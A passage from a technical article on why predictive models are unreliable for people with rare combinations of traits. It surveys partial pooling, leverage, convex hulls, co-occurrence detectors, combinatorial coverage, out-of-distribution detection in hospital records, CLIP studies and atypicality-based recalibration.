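*w* = *n* / (*n* + noise variance / between-cell variance)

Here *n* is the number of matching patients. The noise variance measures how much individual outcomes scatter around the cell's true rate, and for a rate of 30% it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The between-cell variance measures how large interactions usually are, meaning how far the true rates in different cells lie from their additive predictions. If that distance is typically 10 percentage points, this variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The ratio of the two variances is then 21, so for three patients *w* is 3/(3 + 21), or 0.125.

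If the additive prediction is 30% and one of the three patients had a complication, the estimate is 0.125 × 33.3 + 0.875 × 30 = 30.4%. Even if all three had had complications, it would rise only to 39%, and if none had, it would fall only to 26%. So the generic answer, or something close to it, can be the best single guess for a person with a rare combination. The mistake is to state it with the usual confidence. Under the same assumptions, the uncertainty about the true rate depends heavily on the number of matching patients:

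| Matching patients | Weight on the cell's own rate | Approximate 95% range around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±20 points |
| 3 | 0.125 | ±18 points |
| 84 | 0.80 | ±9 points |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | ±2 points |

The three patients barely narrow the range. A model that gives everyone a risk of "30%, plus or minus 2" may have the right number for the pregnant patient, but its range should be about nine times wider.

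Uncertainty about interactions can also change the probability itself, especially when the generic answer is very confident. Suppose a drug is safe for 95% of patients with any one of three conditions. Suppose also that the conditions interact in one out of ten combinations like this, and that the drug then harms 60% of patients. For a patient whose combination is untested, the risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. "Safe" is still the likelier answer, but the right confidence is 89.5%, not 95%. The correction goes in this direction because a risk of 5% has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. (For at least one simple kind of classifier, a theorem also links atypicality to overconfidence.)

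Partial pooling does better than the bound on assumption-free methods because it assumes that interactions in the patient's cell are about as large as those in other cells. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If the typical distance from the additive prediction were 30 points instead of 10, three complications in three patients would raise the estimate to 69%, not 39%. Analysts learn the typical distance mostly from cells with many patients, where interactions may be smaller than in rare cells. Some combinations are rare because they are dangerous, as when doctors avoid prescribing two drugs together.

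### How often the next person will be new

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next person has a combination missing from a model's records. It is the share of records whose combination appears exactly once. If 12,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients have a combination that nobody else there shares, the next patient has about a 12% chance of having a new one.

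This works because each record can stand in for a new person. If one record is removed, its combination will be missing from the rest only if no other record shares it. Repeating this for every record estimates how often a new person's combination will be missing from the data, and the result is the share of records whose combination appears only once. Applied to the drug histories that Hripcsak and colleagues collected, the estimate implies that about 10% of the next diabetes patients and 24% of the next hypertension patients would have a sequence of drugs missing from those records.

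The estimate applies to the population as a whole, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a particular combination is risky. It also wouldn't cover the pregnant patient, whose combination appears three times.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar count for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model (a language model before the later training that turns it into an assistant) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal bound subtracts some corrections, which for birthdays come to about one percentage point if the model is well calibrated and has a billion training examples. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and showed that, in general, the bound can't be made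 much stronger.

The bound doesn't carry over directly to patients. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that has never seen it can only guess. But a patient's traits do contain information about the outcome, so the share of new combinations only measures how often a model has to rely on assumptions about how traits combine, and the error rate may be much lower than that share.

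Kalai and colleagues consider such errors avoidable because a model can answer "I don't know", but they argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess always scores at least as well. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that estimated an 89.5% chance that the drug was safe for the untested combination would then do better to abstain, while one that kept the usual 95% would answer.

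## Detecting rare combinations in tables of records

Even if a model's answers may be unreliable for someone with a rare combination of traits, a detector might recognise the combination and warn the doctor or teacher. Detection is easiest when the data form a table with one row per person and one column per trait. The warnings are useful only if the model's answers are worse for the people the detector flags than for everyone else. Most published tests measure only whether a detector finds unusual records.

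### Hidden extrapolation in regression

Suppose a school has reading and writing marks for 1,000 pupils, and the two marks have a correlation of 0.9. One pupil is 1.5 standard deviations above average in reading and 1.5 below in writing. About one pupil in 15 reads that well, and about as many write that badly, so neither mark is unusual. But on a plot of the two marks, the other pupils form a narrow diagonal band and this pupil is far outside it. A model that predicts this pupil's exam result is extrapolating, although both marks are well within the range of the data.

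Statisticians detect this hidden extrapolation with a quantity called leverage:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Here x is the new person's row of values and X is the table of training records, each with an extra column of ones. X′X captures how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Inverting it gives extra weight to departures in directions where the training data hardly vary. For two standardised marks *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, in a table of *n* records, the formula becomes

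h = (1/*n*) × [1 + (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)]

A pupil 1.5 standard deviations above average in both subjects has a leverage of 0.0034, while the pupil 1.5 above in one subject and 1.5 below in the other has 0.046. The average leverage is the number of columns divided by the number of records, which is 0.003 here. Common cutoffs are two or three times the average, or the highest leverage of any training record.

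Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, added a leverage warning to a statistics program. In one example, a regression predicted diabetes progression from ten patient characteristics. The program searched for the values with the highest predicted progression and chose high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol. Each value was within the range of the data, but the combination is impossible because total cholesterol includes LDL. The combination's leverage was 8.62, while no training patient had more than 0.18.

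Leverage works much less well for the pregnant patient with diabetes and atrial fibrillation. If the three conditions are independent, her leverage in a regression with one column per condition is about 14 times the average. But a patient with diabetes alone already has just over three times the average, because any trait that only 8% of people have puts a patient far from the centre of the data. A cutoff of three times the average would flag everyone with at least one of the conditions, about 16,000 patients. A cutoff set at the highest leverage in the training data would miss her, because the three earlier patients with her conditions have the same leverage as she does.

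Leverage also measures how uncertain a prediction is, but only if the regression has the right form. For a risk of 30%, her leverage gives a 95% range of about ±2 points, because thousands of patients have each condition and the regression can estimate its separate effect precisely. Partial pooling, which allows for interactions, gave ±18 points. If the regression includes every interaction among the three conditions, her leverage rises to 1/3 (one divided by the number of matching patients) and the range to ±52 points. So leverage reflects how rare a combination is only if the regression has a term for that combination. With 20 traits, a regression that includes every single trait, pair and triple needs 1,350 terms, and leverage can't be calculated if nobody in the records has one of those triples.

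The formula also fails when columns outnumber records. Ash and colleagues use a substitute that shrinks the estimated correlations towards zero, which makes it less likely to flag anyone when data are scarce. In simulations with 100 columns, the substitute detected few of the extrapolated points when columns far outnumbered records.

### The convex hull

The convex hull is another way to define the region that the data fill. On a plot of two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. With more variables, a new person is inside the hull if some weighted average of the training records, with no negative weights, equals that person's values. A computer can check this with linear programming. The pupil with opposite marks would be outside the hull.

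But the hull also covers gaps in the data. Suppose patients take up to 10 mg of one medicine or up to 10 mg of another, but never both, so that their doses form an L shape on a plot. A patient taking 5 mg of each is halfway between a patient on 10 mg of the first and a patient on 10 mg of the second. That point is in the hull, although nobody in the records has taken the medicines together. If the medicines interact, the test fails to flag a patient who needs a warning. Leverage has a similar weakness, since it measures distance from the centre of the data and can't detect an empty space between two clusters.

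Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, used an L-shaped dataset to show a weakness in their own detector. It examined each variable separately, so it failed to flag points in the empty corner. They then split the data into two clusters, trained a detector on each, and counted a point as unfamiliar only if both detectors flagged it. In the medicine example, one cluster could hold the patients on the first medicine and the other those on the second. A patient taking both would be unusual in either cluster.

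With yes-or-no traits, the hull test is a search for an exact match. An average of several records can equal "yes" in a column only if every record has "yes" there, so no average of other combinations can equal a new one. The pregnant patient is inside the hull because three earlier patients match her. At a hospital where 12% of new patients have a combination missing from the records, the test would flag all of that 12%.

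Numerical columns cause a similar problem. If measurements scatter symmetrically around their average, a hospital needs twice as many records as columns before even a perfectly average patient has a 50% chance of being inside the convex hull of the records. If the measurements are also independent, the number of records needed for a typical patient grows exponentially with the number of columns. Almost everyone is therefore outside the hull in a wide table, so a warning that a patient is outside it means very little.

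### Comparing a combination with its parts

A detector that looks for improbable records will mostly find people with a single rare trait. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, found this problem in records of containers shipped to the United States. More than 20% of the records had a shipper's name that appeared only once, so a model that estimates the probability of a whole record would rate all of them as unlikely. They used the co-occurrence ratio instead. A rare name lowers both the expected and actual frequency of a combination, so it no longer dominates the score.

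Das (2009) describes the method in full in *Detecting Patterns of Anomalies*. The program takes two sets of up to three columns each and counts how often the record's values in each set occur separately and together. It adds one to every count so that an unseen combination doesn't automatically get a ratio of zero. It repeats this for many pairs of sets and uses the lowest ratio as the record's score. A record counts as anomalous only if its score is below a threshold, which Das varied between 0.001 and 0.02.

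In the pregnant patient's case, suppose that 900 of the hospital's patients have both diabetes and atrial fibrillation. If pregnancy were independent of that pair, 36 of them would be pregnant, but only three are. With the ones added to the counts, the ratio is about 0.11, so even the loosest of Das's thresholds would not flag her. If the hospital had never seen such a patient, the ratio would still be 0.028. At a threshold of 0.02, the method can flag a combination absent from the records only if the expected number of people with it is at least about 50. It would never flag the English patient with six common conditions, because the expected number of such patients was 0.1.

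Das's program might not compare these columns. To save time, it skips pairs with a mutual information below 0.1, where knowing one column helps little in predicting the other. The mutual information between pregnancy and atrial fibrillation would be about 0.003 even if no pregnant patient had the condition. A threshold of 0.1 may suit cargo records with thousands of shippers, but a hospital would need a far lower one.

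Das's main test used 10,000 container records, 1,000 of which had values in one or more columns replaced at random by other values from the same column. The ratio method found the altered records more accurately than either a model of the whole record's probability or a rule-based detector. On computer network records with 41 columns, it did better on most types of attack but clearly worse on password guessing. It took about two hours to score 10,000 network records, while the model of the whole record took 1.6 seconds.

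Bertens and colleagues search for the same kind of anomaly but compare patterns, which can contain several values each. Checking every frequent pattern would take too long, so they first choose a small set that describes the data compactly. They then score each record by its most surprising pair of patterns. In tests, they planted two patterns that each occurred in 20% of records but together only once. Their method always ranked the record containing both patterns first. In datasets of 5,000 records, two older detectors ranked it between about 2,000th and 3,100th on average, no better than random order.

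The planted record was much more surprising than the pregnant patient. Its score is log₂(200), or 7.6, because one would expect 200 records with both patterns in 5,000. The patient's score is log₂(12), or 3.6, if one pattern is pregnancy and the other is the pair of diseases. Bertens and colleagues also found that their method became less reliable as the patterns became less common.

In a census dataset of 48,842 people, the top result from Bertens and colleagues' method was a person recorded as both female and a husband, followed by three people recorded as both male and a wife. Researchers often use this dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Both methods can find surprising combinations, but Bertens and colleagues didn't test whether such predictions were worse for the people they flagged, and Das didn't test any prediction model on the altered container records.

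### Combinations missing from the training data

Software testers have a simpler approach, which is to list the combinations a program has never met. Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of *t*-way combinations in new data that the training data never contained, where *t* is the number of traits in each combination. (A high value therefore means poor coverage.) In this toy table, a model has four training patients and meets one new one:

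| Patient | Diabetes | Atrial fibrillation | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Training 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Training 3 | no | yes | no |
| Training 4 | no | no | no |
| New | yes | yes | yes |

The new patient has three pairs of values. Training patient 1 has diabetes with atrial fibrillation, and training patient 2 has diabetes with pregnancy, but no training patient has atrial fibrillation with pregnancy, so the two-way measure is 1/3. The three-way measure is 1/1 because no training patient has all three values. If a fifth training patient had atrial fibrillation and pregnancy but not diabetes, the two-way measure would fall to 0 and the three-way measure would stay at 1. One earlier patient is enough for a combination to count as seen, so the hospital's actual patient, with three matches, would score 0 on both measures.

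In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues checked whether missing combinations predict errors. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images rotated by various angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark it was, and its region on a map made by another neural network. They flagged any image with a pair of values that never occurred together among the upright images. The last column below is calculated from their results.

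| Rotation | Images flagged | Error rate, flagged | Error rate, not flagged | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 19% | 4% | about 7% |
| 30° | 375 | 49% | 24% | about 7% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 82% | 51% | about 25% |

The flag predicted errors but missed most of them. It also depended on information a real user wouldn't have, because one of the four factors was the digit itself, which the classifier was supposed to identify. Initial experiments without the map region showed no relationship between coverage and error.

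In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) compared the coverage of cases that a classifier got right with that of cases it got wrong. They used six ordinary tables, including one of breast cancer measurements, and left out the class labels. Coverage usually differed between the two groups, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset.

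However, Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group, which can't flag an individual. The comparison is also sensitive to group size. If a classifier is right 92% of the time, its errors form a much smaller group, which would lack more of the training combinations even if its members were typical. They found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, as would be expected if group size caused the differences. The evidence that coverage predicts errors in ordinary tables is therefore weak. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that combinatorial methods for testing neural networks aim for coverage and don't model how an interaction changes the network's behaviour.

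### Density and distance in hospital records

Other detectors measure how densely the training records cluster around a new person's record. A nearest-neighbour detector finds the distance to the most similar training records, and a density detector estimates how often the training population produces similar records. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that models fail where training data are sparse. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* describes a nearest-neighbour density measure that correlates with errors in models of how atoms interact.

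In an early test on hospital records, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, using 588 columns calculated from patients' first 48 hours. They left certain groups out of the training data, such as newborns, patients of one ethnicity or patients with epilepsy, and checked whether the models were less certain about them, because changes in a patient population often appear as new combinations of variables. Nearly every method failed for every group except newborns, who differed from the other patients in the most columns. When they multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most of the neural networks became more confident.

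Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) repeated the exercise in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, using newer detectors and two large intensive care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The table shows three of their detectors. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record, then flags those it reconstructs badly. Local outlier factor compares the density of records around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours. The third detector, in the last column, uses only the confidence of a simple neural network. Each figure is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar patient as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

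| Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Local outlier factor | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From MIMIC-IV, after training on eICU | 96.5% | 96.5% | 51.2% |
| From eICU, after training on MIMIC-IV | 99.8% | 99.2% | 13.4% |
| One eICU measurement multiplied by 10 | 80.5% | 84.4% | 40.5% |
| Different first care unit (MIMIC-IV) | 79.4% | 73.5% | 66.0% |
| Different ethnicity (eICU) | 55.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% |
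| Not over 70 (eICU) | 50.0% | 49.5% | 46.3% |

The detectors easily recognised patients from another database but couldn't recognise younger patients after training on older ones. They failed partly because the benchmark removes the column used to split the patients, as Canevaro and colleagues explain. A detector with access to the age column would have found the younger patients immediately. Without it, many of them may be indistinguishable from older ones, and a model may predict their outcomes equally well. The low figures therefore don't prove that these detectors would miss a rare combination whose traits are all in the table. The 13.4% figure is more worrying, because it means the network was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about its own.

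Newer detectors have improved on these results only in some respects. Canevaro and colleagues report the best average score on three eICU benchmarks, which include the splits by age and ethnicity. But it is hard to tell from an average over easy and hard cases how well a detector does on the hard ones. On a collection of general anomaly tables, *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that two simple methods scored close behind its new one. A density model built from bell curves scored 87.9% and a nearest-neighbour detector scored 87.1%.

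A test by Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, comes closer to detecting rare combinations. From 61 tables, they created artificial records that kept the usual range of values in each column but disturbed the way the columns vary together. Their detector, which compares records only on the columns that help predict the outcome, ranked first on these records. It also did best on five datasets of cancer patients' gene activity, but older methods were better at finding records with more extreme values in single columns. Lu and Ishwaran disturbed only columns that another program had rated as predictive, which favours a detector that concentrates on such columns. They also did not measure whether predictions for the artificial records were wrong.

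### Which columns to include

Irrelevant columns can make a distance detector miss a rare combination. Apart from her three exact matches, the pregnant patient closely resembles the hospital's other pregnant patients with diabetes, who differ from her in atrial fibrillation by 4.6 on a standardised scale. If the table also has 50 unrelated measurements, two patients typically differ by about 10 on those alone. Atrial fibrillation then raises the total distance only to √(10² + 4.6²), or about 11. A detector would hardly register this increase, because distances between ordinary patients vary by more than that.

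Choosing only the columns that predict the outcome, as Lu and Ishwaran do, reduces this dilution and removes traits such as the number of vowels in a surname. But if a trait affects the outcome only in combination with two others, and almost nobody in the records has all three, the trait will look irrelevant and the program may drop it. A doctor or pharmacologist who knows how the conditions affect each other could keep it in. Das's program also lets users exclude combinations that don't interest them, so a medical tool could ignore unusual mixtures of demographic traits and look only for unusual symptoms.

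Numerical columns also require choosing how wide a range to treat as one value, because no combination repeats if age is recorded to the day. *SECODA* (Foorthuis, 2020) uses a series of narrower and narrower ranges. It splits each numerical column into two ranges, counts how many records share each full combination, then splits the columns more finely and counts again. The final score is a weighted average of these counts, so records that stand out even with broad ranges get the most anomalous scores. The paper's example of a rare combination is a lioness with a mane, since female lions and manes are each common. Because the program counts full combinations, nearly every record in a table with many columns would soon be unique.

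### False alarms

The more combinations a detector checks, the more ordinary people it flags. A table with 41 columns has 820 pairs of columns. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of containing an unfamiliar combination by coincidence, and the chances are independent, 56% of ordinary records will have at least one. Das ran into this problem with the network records. A version of the program that looked for rare combinations without dividing by the frequencies of their parts produced so many false alarms that Das left it out of the graphs.

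The threshold is often set by convention. Foorthuis's program stops when slightly more than 0.3% of records count as anomalies, a figure that comes from the common rule that an outlier is more than three standard deviations from the average. In the hospital's 100,000 records, the program would flag about 300 patients, whether 30 or 3,000 patients were at special risk.

A better detector that flagged all three pregnant patients and only 1% of everyone else would still flag about 1,000 other patients. Some of them might have different dangerous combinations, but the doctor couldn't tell which.

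The hospital could check whether the warnings are worth reading by comparing the model's error rates for flagged and unflagged patients. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, the hospital would need outcomes for about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large hospital could collect that many because the flagged group would include people with many different rare combinations. But the comparison wouldn't show which combinations cause the errors.

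### Why free text is harder

All of these methods work only if someone has already put the traits into columns. A person asking a chatbot for advice might write that she is 12 weeks along, takes metformin and keeps feeling her heart flutter. A program would have to work out that she is pregnant, probably has diabetes and may have atrial fibrillation. Searching for the word "diabetes" would miss her and wrongly match a patient whose notes say "no history of diabetes". If she doesn't mention a condition, she may not have it or may have left it out.

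Bertens and colleagues came across a similar problem when they applied their method to 859 abstracts from a data mining conference. The most anomalous abstract combined "pattern mining" with "training", two terms that rarely appear together in that field. The combination was unusual only because the abstract used "training" to mean physical exercise rather than in its usual sense.

A language model's training text has no row for each person. One patient may appear in several documents, and one document may describe thousands of patients, so counting documents wouldn't show how many people have a combination of traits. Researchers therefore use other signals of rarity, such as atypicality scores computed inside neural networks and language models' estimates of how unusual a description is.

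## Experiments on classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "broom" or "fluid around the lung". Researchers have tested whether classifiers make more mistakes on rare combinations and whether their confidence falls accordingly. Most of these experiments use photographs rather than patient records, because researchers can count what the training captions mention and generate a test image of almost any combination.

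### Objects that rarely appear together

CLIP, a type of neural network that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned images. It converts images and texts into lists of numbers, which it uses to score how well an image matches a text. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a broom", and picks the best match.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tests a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Qu and Xie calculated the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio for each pair of the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in the captions. They chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an object from ImageNet, a standard image classification test, with a second word. A language model wrote a caption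 for each pair, an image generator drew it, and CLIP had to name the ImageNet object.

Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest ratios than on the 5% with the highest. The gap was 10 points when the researchers instead pasted a small picture of another object onto real photographs. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest. Extra training on photographs with pasted pictures cut the gap to 1 point on other such photographs but made almost no difference on the generated images.

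Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between the ratio and accuracy on the generated images. Since CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, this must be a correlation between averages over many images. For single images, a gap of 14 points between the two extremes implies a correlation below about 0.1, so the ratio is a weak predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, seem to have found the opposite. They had several CLIP models search a standard collection for the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph. A search succeeded if the right item was among the first ten results. They then picked out the test items whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together.

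In searches for photographs, the models did about as well on these new sets of objects as on familiar ones. In searches for captions, they did slightly worse, but still well. Their success rose steadily with how often the individual objects appeared in the training data. The researchers summarised those frequencies with a geometric mean, which one rare object pulls down sharply. For two objects seen 1,000,000 times and 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The researchers concluded that CLIP mainly struggles with rare objects and can recombine common ones.

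### Whether the two CLIP studies conflict

The studies defined a new combination differently. Wiedemer and colleagues required only that the full set of objects be new. A photograph of six objects would count as new even if the training data contained thousands of examples of each of their 15 pairs. By this definition, 89% to 98% of the items in the caption searches were new.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. If the collection has few other zebras, CLIP could find a photograph of a zebra beside a sofa by recognising the zebra alone. An unusual pair of objects might make the photograph easier to find, because nothing else in the collection resembles it. Qu and Xie allowed one answer instead of ten, and the second object in their images could only help or distract.

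There is some evidence that CLIP uses surrounding objects as clues. Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, on yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was yes. It was right more often when the things mentioned in the question commonly occur together. If a broom is easier to name beside a dustpan, part of the 14-point gap exists because familiar pairs raise accuracy, rather than because rare pairs lower it.

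A low ratio also doesn't always mean few examples. Two words that each appear in a million of the 400 million captions would appear together in 2,500 by chance, so even a ratio of 0.1 leaves 250 examples. Two words that each appear in 20,000 captions would appear together by chance in only one.

The results are compatible if CLIP's accuracy depends mostly on how well it has learned each object and drops by several points when the objects form an unusual combination. A better test would predict success on the same images from both single-object frequencies and the co-occurrence ratio.

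Neither study tests the most dangerous kind of rare combination, in which the parts interact and change the right answer. A broom is still a broom whatever is beside it, so a model that recognises each object can always give the right answer. When two medicines interact, the right answer depends on the combination, so recognising each medicine is not enough. The 14-point gap shows that performance can drop even without an interaction.

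### Predicting failures from a model's internal features

Counts may also be the wrong way to predict failures. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict them from how a network represents each concept separately. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal list of numbers. Two concepts interfere when their directions are close, but when the directions are at right angles, later parts of the network can read one concept without disturbance from the other.

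Their interference score uses the cosine of the angle between two concepts' directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. For each concept in a combination, they add up its cosines with all the others, ignoring minus signs, and divide by the number of concepts. The score is the highest of these results. A developer could calculate it before testing any examples of the combination.

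Researchers compared the interference score with co-occurrence in small networks that translate invented commands, such as "jump twice", into actions. They had trained the networks themselves, so they could count everything in the training data. Across 13 settings, the correlation between a command's average co-occurrence and a correct answer ranged from −0.02 to −0.14. For interference, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to −0.28 and was stronger than for co-occurrence in 11 of the 13 settings.

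These correlations are for single commands, so they can't be compared with the 0.97 for averages in the CLIP study. Their sign is more surprising, because commands made of words that often occur together failed slightly more often. One possible reason is that the most common words in such an artificial language appear in long, difficult commands. The comparison also used average co-occurrence, not the ratio.

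A further experiment suggests that networks trained on identical data fail on partly different combinations of traits, a difference that no count of that data could predict. Lu and colleagues trained networks on exactly the same examples, varying only the random starting point, and kept the 75 that made enough errors to study. For each network, they ranked the interference scores from all 75 networks, from worst to best, by how well they predicted that network's errors. The network's own scores came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance, a small but statistically significant difference.

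The interference score also predicted errors by small language models on two-step factual questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. But it did so only after the researchers subtracted the average representation of each broad type of question. Without that step, the score's correlation with correct answers was 0.18 instead of −0.21. The score would need similar adjustments, and new tests, before anyone used it on combinations of medical conditions.

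### Atypical inputs and overconfidence

A lower accuracy on rare combinations would do less harm if confidence fell by the same amount. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied this with a broader measure, atypicality. For an input *x*, it is

a(x) = −max log P(x | y)

where the maximum is over the classes *y*. The score is high if the input would be improbable for every class. To estimate it, they assumed that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in the network's internal features, and that all the clouds have the same shape. The score then depends on the distance to the nearest cloud's centre, adjusted for how the features vary together. Leverage uses the same kind of adjusted distance, so atypicality can in principle detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. It will miss the combination if the network's features have lost one of the traits.

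Combining atypicality with confidence gives four kinds of prediction:

| Input | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Reliable, e.g. an ordinary photo of a golden retriever | Ambiguous, e.g. a picture that could be a hog or a comic book |
| Atypical | Extrapolation, e.g. a toy hog unlike anything in the training data | Untrustworthy, e.g. an origami hog |

The borderline pupil with 2,000 precedents is an ambiguous case. The pregnant patient with diabetes and atrial fibrillation would involve extrapolation if the model were confident about her and its features reflected how unusual she is.

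Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs than on typical inputs with the same stated confidence. The pattern held for image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca 7B, an early open language model. For Alpaca, they scored a prompt as more atypical the lower the probability the model assigned to it. Each extra word tends to lower that probability, so a long description of a patient might look atypical merely because it is long.

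They also proved a version of this result for logistic regression. The theorem assumes many features that follow independent bell curves, with small effects that add exactly on the log-odds scale. Suppose inputs are sorted into equal-sized groups by their distance from the average input. With enough records, and a fixed ratio of features to records, the fitted model is overconfident on average, and more so in each group farther from the average input.

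Roughly, this happens because noise in the fitted coefficients makes the predicted log-odds too extreme. Suppose the true log-odds are on average 80% of the prediction. For a typical person with predicted log-odds of 0.5, the model gives a probability of 62% when the true figure is about 60%. For an atypical person with predicted log-odds of 1.5, the same proportional error means the model gives 82% when the true figure is about 77%, a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of 2.

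The theorem is only loosely about rare combinations. Its features are independent and equally variable, so a person is atypical if they are far from the average in any direction, including on a single trait. The features also don't interact. The model's overconfidence comes only from having too few records for the number of features, and more records of any kind would reduce it. An interaction that the model left out would cause an additional error.

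### Recalibrating by atypicality

The usual way to reduce overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log-probabilities by one number and rescales them to add up to 1. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs needed a larger number than typical ones. Their alternative, atypicality-aware recalibration, uses

new log-probability = φ(a) × old log-probability + class score

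before rescaling. The multiplier φ(a) depends on atypicality through three fitted coefficients, and each class has one fitted score. If a model gives two classes 90% and 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. With equal class scores and a multiplier of 0.5, the odds become 3 to 1, so the confidence falls to 75%.

In a two-class problem, temperature scaling doesn't change which people have the highest confidence, so a hospital that always answers the most confident 80% of cases will answer the same ones with or without it. Atypicality-aware recalibration can rank an unusual patient below a typical patient who started with the same confidence. But it lowers confidence as much for a harmless rare combination of traits as for an equally atypical dangerous one.

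The best-known test used photographs of skin conditions in nine classes. It compared a proposed method, which used no skin-tone labels, with ordinary temperature scaling and with temperature scaling done separately for each range of skin tones. With the proposed method, accuracy in the worst group was 69%, higher than the 63% in the best group under the other two. Its largest calibration error in any group was 7.2 points, close to the 6.2 points in the best group under the other two.

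The accuracy result is weaker evidence for atypicality than it seems. Neither temperature scaling nor the multiplier φ(a) can change which class ranks first, so the gain depended on the class scores, which the other two methods lacked. A comparison with class scores alone would show how much atypicality contributed. The skin-tone groups were also defined by a single trait and had between 131 and 1,950 images each in the recalibration data, which makes them a much easier case than a combination of traits shared by only three patients.

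Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a similar adjustment to sets of possible answers that are meant to include the correct one 95% of the time. For atypical, low-confidence images, the standard sets included the correct answer too rarely. Sets built with separate thresholds by atypicality and confidence included it more often, but with one of the two methods tested, the average set grew from 4.2 to 9.1 classes.

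### A later test on unfamiliar subtypes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a model might learn "animal" from birds and cats and then be tested on deer. The table gives average results for one network, ResNet-50, on four image datasets.

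| Images | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 91% | 61% | 93% | 82% |
| 17 living categories | 89% | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| 26 man-made categories | 84% | 45% | 88% | 72% |
| 25 orders of species | 76% | 64% | 87% | 83% |

Confidence fell in every case, but the drop was only 27% to 42% as large as the drop in accuracy. The losses were smallest for the orders of species, where the network had trained on an average of 137 species per order, compared with only two subtypes for each of the living and man-made categories. That fits the idea that a model can handle an empty cell if it has trained on many similar ones.

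The researchers also damaged images of familiar subtypes until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. The damage lowered confidence by 17 points on average, compared with 10 points for unseen subtypes. Networks therefore seem to lose more confidence on a poor picture than on a clear picture of something new. This suggests that confidence may not drop much for rare combinations of common traits, since a record of ordinary values shows no sign of damage.

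Recalibration on seen subtypes, a standard remedy, reduced the extra calibration error but didn't remove it. Su and colleagues also tried three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but all three flagged unseen subtypes only weakly. One of them measures the distance to the nearest class centre, which makes it very similar to the 2023 atypicality score. The study didn't test atypicality-aware recalibration itself, but this result casts doubt on the signal that the method relies on. A deer is also a new kind of thing for such a network, rather than a new combination of familiar traits.

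### When abstaining makes a group worse off

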